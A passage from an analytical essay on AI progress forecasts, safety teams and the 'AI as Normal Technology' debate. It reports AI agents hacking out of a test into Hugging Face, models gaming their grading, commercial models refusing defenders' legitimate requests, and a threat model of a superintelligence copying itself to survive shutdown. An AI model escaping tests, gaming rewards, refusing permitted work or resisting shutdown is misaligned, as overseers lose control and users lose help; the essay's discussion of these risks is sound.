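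A standard formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows how much this could matter. If AI makes a share a of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 60% of research ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 2.2 times as fast. Making AI infinitely fast at that 60% would only raise the figure to 2.5. A tenfold speed-up would require automating at least 90% of the work, including the parts that AI now does worst. OpenAI also expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

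Models may be weak at choosing what to work on. Newsroom America reports that METR, in its November update, asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training on reward helps less with choosing research directions, because nobody can quickly check whether a choice was good.

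Davidson observes that speed has already doubled without a shortage of computing power preventing it. This counts against the strictest versions of the bottleneck objection, though a bottleneck could still appear later. He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate its own research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence.

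People could also slow the loop down on purpose. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

### What the forecasters expect

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of models on human preferences, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he fears models are learning to game their grading, because training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people. That is a reason to expect bad behaviour, but his three-year timeline also depends on models becoming far more capable in that time. Geoffrey Hinton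 said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, warned later that month that "we're racing towards huge dangers". He worries that society is not ready for what is coming, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. The reputations of these three men are a reason to take the question seriously but cannot settle it, because LeCun is just as eminent and disagrees with them.

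The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander also wrote the essay comparing next-token prediction with evolution. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research itself, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates, the dates by which they gave it even odds of having happened, were somewhat later.

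Their forecasts have shifted in both directions since then. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%. By then Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median estimate earlier, to mid-2028, partly because of the faster growth in time horizons.

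Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all returned to a forecast of 2027 because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. They calculated that the speed-up in research was five months ahead of their original scenario.

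Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up of this size by November. Either something very unlikely happened, or the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. They lean towards the second explanation but could not work out where the model went wrong. A single report with most of its key evidence removed is weak grounds for moving the expected date by more than a year, though it is reasonable to revise a forecast after a surprise.

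### The "dead end" and the programmers

Yann LeCun, a professor at NYU, warned in the New York Times in January 2026 that the AI industry was heading for a "dead end". According to NYU (2026), he argues that a heavy emphasis on language models could stall the development of genuinely intelligent systems, which will need designs that better understand the physical world. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers agree.

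He may be right about robots, but his view gives limited support to the fourth premise, because somebody could find the new designs soon, and LeCun founded a company to find them. Language models could also bring human-like intelligence closer without reaching it themselves, by helping researchers find whatever comes next, and research on software is among the things they do best.

People who compare benchmark results with real work raise a more direct challenge. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can score, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam found that this was 133 times OpenAI's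 internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes), and that the gap is widening.

Some of that gap comes from the 80% standard. People at work hand over tasks that turn out to be impossible or badly explained, and if a fifth of requests were like that, no system could reach 80%. The gap is smaller at the 50% standard, since OpenAI's agents succeed at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The change over time also matters more for the fourth premise than the level does. On METR's curve with β set to 1, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means that the horizon almost tripled, doubling about every four and a half months. The calculation is rough, and the tasks that researchers hand over also changed during those months. But it suggests that AI is much less capable at real work than the benchmarks imply, while improving there at a similar rate.

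METR's own research produced the result that sceptics quote most, that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers by 19%. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* lists this result alongside the six years of exponential growth. The trial involved 16 developers and 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

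The trial gives strong reason not to trust people's impressions of how much AI helps them, including those of researchers at AI companies. Its result is compatible with a growing time horizon, because METR's horizon compares AI with a competent newcomer to a project, whereas these programmers had years of experience with their own code. The trial also tested tools that are now nearly two years old. In an update the following February, METR (2026) reported that AI was probably saving developers time by then. It could not tell how much, because many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

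### The danger of extending a trend

No exponential trend lasts forever, but growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. METR acknowledges that early data cannot show where the ceiling is, though it sees no sign of slowing so far.

Even if the trend continues, it is hard to say when it will reach an important threshold. One possible threshold is a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach that length in mid-2028 if it doubles every four months and in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven. Uncertainty in the starting figure widens the range to between late 2027 and early 2031. The choice of threshold is also partly arbitrary. Kokotajlo once required an 80% horizon of three years before he would call coding automated, but cut that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead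 (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use the chart, which they often post as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. METR also rejects that reading. An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a day of most people's work, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score.

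### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but that progress had been much slower. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and decided within two months that she had been much too conservative.

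| Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour horizon by August 2025, a possibility Greenblatt had taken seriously | About 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
| 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% | Too fast |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 (Cotra, January 2026) | About 12 hours by February | Too slow, in her own view |
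| AI research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026 (Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz) | About 1.9 times at Anthropic, on METR's estimate | Too slow |

Most forecasts for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred, while most for 2026 predicted slower progress. Sceptics' predictions are harder to assess because they seldom include a number or a date. Marcus's claim of a "point of diminishing returns" does not fit the past year, in which Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and scores on new reasoning games rose steeply. LeCun's "dead end" claim concerns the physical world, so those results do not test it.

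A sceptic can fairly use this record against anyone who is sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2027. It counts at least as much against the fourth premise, which is also a confident forecast. Progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* would still have brought superintelligence by about mid-2029.

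## Whether it is too early for dedicated safety teams

The autocomplete argument assumes that safety work can wait until AI is much more capable, so companies do not yet need dedicated safety teams. People can believe this without thinking that AI will stay weak, because engineers may be unable to make a machine safe until they know how it will work. In that case, starting early wastes money and talent.

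### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that this needed new methods, because developers controlled chatbots by having people judge their answers, which would stop working once the answers were too hard for people to judge. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a huge scale to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI set a deadline of four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

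The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the other 25 or so members to different jobs in the company. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

Leike, by contrast, wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024), and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said OpenAI had never explained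 how it would count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

Leike had said it was urgent to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Yann LeCun replied that people would first need at least a faint idea of how to build a system "smarter than a house cat", as Slashdot reports, citing the Wall Street Journal.

LeCun's claim about the pace of AI progress looks much weaker now that a language model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it may still hold for skill in the physical world. He also implied that nobody can work on controlling a machine without a design for it. That objection would matter even if progress were fast, but it applies only to research on future systems. OpenAI had said from the start that Superalignment's work was in addition to its efforts to make ChatGPT and other current models safer.

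Earlier research suggests that safety work does not always have to wait for a system's design. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions were used to train the figure, which learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Chatbots like today's did not exist then, but five years later OpenAI used the same basic method to turn a base model into ChatGPT.

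Superalignment's best-known experiment also used existing models as substitutes for future ones. In December 2023 the team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, to imitate how people might one day have to supervise a system cleverer than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model and came close to the level of GPT-3.5, though it did worse than when it trained on correct answers. The method worked less well on the kind of data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The experiment shows that people can start studying this problem before a superintelligence exists, though not that they could control one.

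### Aircraft in the 1920s

In the same exchange, LeCun compared Leike to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that jets are very safe today because engineers spent decades refining them, and that AI will become safe in the same way. He has used versions of this comparison for years, and in June 2026 he repeated it to oppose an AI treaty proposed by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama.

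By the mid-1920s, however, plenty of people were already working on aviation safety:

- In 1910 Britain's Royal Aero Club began to issue certificates to pilots.
- In 1912 the club investigated a fatal crash at Brooklands and published its findings.
- In 1915 the British army's flying corps appointed an inspector of accidents, whose office grew into today's Air Accidents Investigation Branch.
- In 1919 the Paris Convention required aircraft on international flights to have certificates of airworthiness and licensed crews.
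- In 1926 the United States passed a law under which the federal government licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated crashes.

The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. To find out why, investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate thousands of flights, until the repeated strain cracked the metal and the cabin tore open.

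LeCun is right that some safety work has to wait for the design. Nobody could have tested a pressurised jet airliner in 1925, because none existed. But the Comet investigators did not have to invent accident investigation, which was about forty years old. Engineers had also studied the kind of cracking found in the Comet when it occurred in railway axles in the nineteenth century. Early safety work gave the investigators trained people and methods they could adapt to a new machine.

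The comparison also fits today's AI better than LeCun intended, because language models are already in service, as mail planes were in 1925. The history of aviation is therefore a reason to have safety staff for them now. LeCun's argument is stronger against safety research on machines that nobody has built.

LeCun accepts that engineers will make mistakes with AI and that some people may get hurt, as they did with cars and aeroplanes, but he does not think one could wipe out humanity. Learning from accidents works if each one is small enough to survive and visible enough to study. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 because he thought the company relied too much on this approach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that trial and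 error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that he would rather see AI companies run like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" and slow planning before each release.

Whether aircraft or nuclear plants are the better comparison for AI depends on how bad the worst AI accident could be. We cannot learn this from the history of aviation, because a plane crash can threaten only the people on board and on the ground below.

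### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has landed on Mars, and overpopulation there would take so long to develop that people would have ample time to respond.

Stuart Russell answered in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that when to start preparing depends on how long it will take as well as on how far off the danger is. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to work on a defence. He also thought that Ng had chosen the wrong problem on Mars. AI companies are trying to build machines with human-level abilities, so a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what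 people would breathe there.

Russell is right about preparation, but his asteroid comparison makes the case for it look easier than it is. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit and know what a collision would do, whereas nobody can calculate when superintelligence will arrive or be certain that it will. A sceptic can therefore accept Russell's principle and still think the danger too uncertain to spend much on. Ng's comparison understates the case for preparing, because it assumes that the danger will develop slowly enough for people to see it coming.

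### How much warning a company needs

If METR's time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during L months of preparation, so its growth in that time depends heavily on how fast it doubles.

Suppose a company needs 18 months to hire safety researchers, build tests and learn to act on the results. If the horizon doubles every 6 months, it grows 8-fold in that time, so a 12-hour horizon would become 96 hours. If it doubles every 24 months, it grows about 1.7-fold (2^(18/24) ≈ 1.7), and a 12-hour horizon would become about 20 hours.

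Suppose also that the company wants to be ready by the time the horizon is eight times as long as it is today.

| Doubling time | Growth during 18 months of preparation | Time until the horizon is 8 times as long | Latest time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23-fold | 12 months | 6 months ago |
| 6 months | 8-fold | 18 months | Now |
| 24 months | 1.7-fold | 72 months | In 54 months |

METR's recent estimates put the doubling time close to four months, and at that rate this company is already late. If progress slowed to a doubling every two years, it could wait four and a half years. The 18 months and the factor of eight are illustrative, and nobody knows the true figures. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years, long enough for a horizon that doubles every six months to grow 256-fold.

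A sceptic who wants to wait must therefore believe that progress will be slow, that preparation will take little time, or that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable. The company also needs somebody measuring progress so that it notices if the trend changes.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but do not yet know enough to see which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unsurfaced roads.

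Sceptics can argue that early warnings may focus on the wrong problem, as when people complained about the dust raised by early cars. Much early writing on AI risk imagined machines pursuing a goal that a programmer had written down, and it barely considered systems that learn from text. Today's safety researchers may be making a similar mistake. People who worry about AI can point out that reducing the harm from cars had become very difficult by the time whole cities depended on them.

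Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to find out quickly when they had made a mistake, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By that standard, a safety team is a good early step. Part of its job is to discover what the problems are, and a company can close it in days, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. A law is much harder to undo, so Collingridge's dilemma is a better reason for delaying a law than for delaying a safety team.

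### The checkpoints argument

Another argument for waiting is that people will have many chances to intervene before AI becomes truly dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets this out in formal premises. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and be unable to switch it off. On this argument, people can prevent the disaster because they could intervene at each of these steps.

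The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was wiping them out and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though he worried more about misuse than about superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and break into military networks without anyone granting it access. It could also survive a shutdown by keeping copies of itself in many places. This reply depends heavily on their definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. Such a machine would get past almost any obstacle,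 but a sceptic can doubt that anyone will build one. The later checkpoints look more useful against a system that is better than people at some things and still needs data centres that people control.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system. This would require developers to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to. New abilities have sometimes appeared without warning, and companies that profit from AI have reason to play down the risks. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading AI company joined.

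OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed evidence on whether people use chances to intervene. Its staff saw several warning signs but let the tests continue, and its agents then broke into Hugging Face. Afterwards, the company paused some training for two weeks. Such a chance helps only if somebody recognises it and has the authority to act. The checkpoints argument is therefore a poor reason to do without safety staff, since recognising danger is a large part of their job.

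### What safety teams do, and what happened to them

Most safety work concerns products that are already on sale or soon will be. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI from 2024 to 2026, was responsible for getting models to behave as intended, training them with rewards for following written rules, and overseeing tests for dangerous abilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). LeCun relies on such work too. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to 박. This requires people to decide which answers are dangerous, train the model to avoid them and check that the training worked.

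Several companies have nevertheless closed or split up teams that did related work. Twitter cut its group on the ethics of machine learning in November 2022, when Elon Musk laid off about half the staff after buying the company. In March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had employed about 30 people in 2020. It kept a separate office that writes its rules on responsible AI. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, saying this would bring them closer to product development. These teams mostly dealt with problems such as bias and privacy, so closing them is weak evidence about attitudes to the risk of losing control of AI. Google DeepMind, by contrast, created a new organisation for AI safety and alignment in February 2024.

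OpenAI has reorganised its safety work most often. Weeks after closing its Superalignment team, it set up a committee to make recommendations on safety and security, with Sam Altman among the committee's leaders (Fortune, 2024). In October 2024 it disbanded a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. In July 2026 it placed its safety teams under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety, and Heidecke left. According to Stan, the July change was the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader.

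The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, at the end of July 2026, weeks after the intrusion into Hugging Face. The newspaper said the aim was to streamline the company before selling shares to the public. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that it still existed and that research leaders for each kind of danger reported to the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In both accounts, senior staff in different teams now handle different dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking.

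Some lists of lost safety teams also include OpenAI's mission alignment team, which had seven members when the company disbanded it in early 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Despite its name, the team did not do technical safety research.

These companies said they wanted to save money, simplify the organisation or bring safety staff closer to products. None gave the weakness of AI as its reason. An article in Lawfare offered a harsher explanation for the end of Superalignment, which was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Internal politics may also explain much of it. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and Kahn's sources said that without Sutskever the team had nobody influential enough to secure computing power. One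 source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning.

### Safety work without a separate team

A company can do safety work without a separate safety team, and there are good arguments for doing so. The engineers who train a model know it best and can fix a problem before it reaches customers. A separate team may find the problem too late or lack the influence to get it fixed. OpenAI publicly promised resources to Superalignment, a separate team, but managers could still turn down its requests. When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn describes this as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theories about future ones.

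The method that Christiano and Leike developed in 2017 supports this view. It made models both more useful and less likely to give harmful answers, so the people working on each goal had good reason to work together.

The arrangement works less well when the two goals conflict. A manager whose success depends on launching a product in June has a reason to see a worrying test result as inconclusive. Aviation has had this problem too. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a congressional inquiry in 2020 reported conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf. They were skilled engineers who worked close to the product, but their employer wanted the aircraft approved. Research on future systems is especially easy to postpone because it does nothing for the next launch.

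Splitting the work among several teams also makes it easier to overlook dangers that concern more than one of them. Constantin argues that under the new arrangement at OpenAI, no single team sees the whole picture. An agent that uses its hacking skills to escape a test is a problem for both security staff and researchers who study model behaviour, and each group may assume the other is dealing with it.

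Safety staff also need to be able to report bad news, whichever team they are on. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers replied that their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Both could be right, since a dismissal can be justified and still discourage other employees from speaking up.

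Nobody has shown that either dedicated safety teams or safety work spread across engineering teams reliably produces safer AI. A company could combine them, with engineers who build in safeguards and a small independent group that checks the results. The case for integration does not support the claim that safety work is premature, because it assumes the work is worth doing now. Outsiders can judge whether a company is serious about safety by asking who can delay a release and how much computing power safety research receives. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team was vague, but it gave reporters a figure to check.

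## The strongest form of the view: AI as a normal technology

A sceptic can concede most of what the autocomplete argument denies and still oppose drastic measures against AI. The best-known argument of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They think that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely and that AI will transform society as electricity did. They reject the idea that AI is "akin to a separate species", and argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

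### Invention, products and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as the language model, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through society, which may depend on new habits, laws and ways of organising work. They argue that the benefits and harms of AI come mostly from its use, in the later stages, so faster invention alone does little to bring them about sooner.

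If a new ability takes 6 months to invent, 18 months to turn into a product, and 15 years to spread, the whole process lasts 17 years, and inventing twice as fast would shorten it by only 3 months. These numbers are illustrative, but electricity followed a similar pattern. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed in productivity figures. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

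AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Danger also slows learning by practice. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by trial and error.

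### What test scores leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters keep mistaking progress in methods, which benchmarks measure, for usefulness at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models retrieve well, while the tasks that would change the profession most, such as preparing a court filing, have no single right answer. They conclude that the easier a task is to score, the less it usually resembles professional work.

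High benchmark scores alone cannot refute *AI as Normal Technology*. In November 2025, its authors and three *AI 2027* authors signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Both sides also expected in the statement that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the results OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt, proved them wrong more than two years early.

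### Power, intelligence and control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should worry about how much power AI has, meaning its ability to change its environment. Many warnings focus instead on intelligence, and start from the idea that a machine much more intelligent than people would outwit them. But people today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors and far more power, because of their knowledge and tools. A very capable AI system would likewise be dangerous only if it gained power, and people have some control over whether it does.

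Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from it, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting it to act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power from it. They want developers to borrow methods from engineering and computer security:

- audits before a system goes into use and at intervals afterwards;
- monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly;
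- fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop it at a set limit;
- "least privilege", the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires;
- designs that let people undo what a system has done.

"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't recommend having a person approve every action an AI system takes, because the person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

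OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face partly supports this approach, since better isolation would have prevented it. But it also counts against the claim that harm comes from using AI and not from developing it, because the more damaging of the two models was an unreleased prototype being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor could count such a test as use, but then the slow process they describe, from invention to diffusion, would not protect against this kind of harm.

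They do expect AI to level off in two areas, predicting that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites evidence from the Forecasting Research Institute that language models already beat the median member of the public at forecasting. The best human forecasters were still about 20% ahead, but the institute projected that this lead would disappear by mid-2027.

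The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted such tests, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion and often give to charity willingly. The finding therefore doesn't refute their prediction, but the prediction covers much less than persuasion in general.

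### Why they oppose drastic measures

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when research might show that it was zero all along, and they put catastrophic misalignment in this class. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such risks with nuclear war, where no amount of measurement would remove the uncertainty. The LessWrong essay objects that AI is more like nuclear war, since the outcome depends on billions of choices that people have not yet made. Both descriptions are partly right, because research can show whether a given model deceives its makers but not what every company will do with the next one.

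The usual way to decide under uncertainty is to multiply the size of a possible loss by its probability. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $100 billion and prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. The restriction is worthwhile if the disaster is more than 1% likely, so by this method someone who puts the chance at 10% would support it and someone who puts it at 0.1% would oppose it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that estimates of AI risk often differ by a factor of 100 or more. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on such weak grounds.

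*AI Is Not Normal Technology* answers that even a small probability should count because the possible loss is so great. That is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore the risk, although the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction. Refusing to estimate probabilities does not avoid the problem, because a government that leaves powerful models unrestricted is also betting on an uncertain outcome.

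Narayanan and Kapoor's main worry is that defending against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Confining powerful models to a few companies would make a superintelligence easier to watch, but it would also concentrate wealth and power and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw could affect them all. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that making powerful models widely available is also dangerous, since it could release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

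### The argument in premises

Written out in the same way as the autocomplete argument, their case looks like this:

1. AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, which spreads slowly.
2. Test scores say little about how soon AI will change the world.
3. A capable system is dangerous only if it gains power, and people can limit its power.
4. Ordinary methods of control can work even if nobody solves alignment.
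5. Drastic restrictions would do serious harm if AI is normal, and nobody has good enough evidence that it is not.

Conclusion: governments should strengthen society's defences and gather evidence, and should not restrict who may hold powerful models.

| Premise of the autocomplete argument | What Narayanan and Kapoor do with it | Their position |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Drop it | The argument applies to every kind of AI, however it works. |
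| Ability | Drop it | Abilities will keep growing, with a few exceptions such as forecasting. |
| Harm | Replace it | AI can do serious harm, depending on the power people give it and the defences they build. |
| Pace | Replace it | Abilities may grow quickly, but their effects will take decades. |
| Timing | Replace it | Safety research and stronger defences should start now, and only drastic restrictions should wait. |

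"AI as Normal Technology" accepts none of the five premises and also rejects the conclusion. It calls for regulation where market forces do not make companies careful enough, so anyone who cites it as a reason to have no rules or no safety staff has misread it.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a policy of resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted much of their account of the economy but was far more worried about hacking and biological weapons. They replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which sets out the policy in more detail. For computer security, they want experts to use AI to search for weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and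 rewards for people who report flaws. To prevent biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic genetic material and track dangerous substances, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

They call the alternative "nonproliferation", after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort has been partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think restrictions on AI would delay its spread by a few months at most, because the techniques for building it are widely known. Epoch AI's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) broadly supports them. It means anybody will soon be able to download a model with hacking abilities close to those of today's best commercial models.

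Restrictions can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, because companies can test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders can. Restrictions that delay attackers by a few months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking skills so that they could repair their software first. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient.

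The theory that institutions adopt AI slowly creates a difficulty for the policy of resilience. "AI as Normal Technology" concedes that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", but hospitals and thousands of schools and small government offices do. If they change as slowly as the theory predicts, attackers will often get the new tools before the defences are ready. The paper accepts that the transition will not be smooth by default, and it attributes the neglect of resilience to the American government's difficulty in passing laws, finding money and getting agencies to cooperate. These are reasons to doubt that resilience will arrive in time, though they don't make restrictions easier to enforce.

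The other half of the policy is to reduce uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research into how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and protect employees who reveal dangers. These measures are useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### The safety research they support

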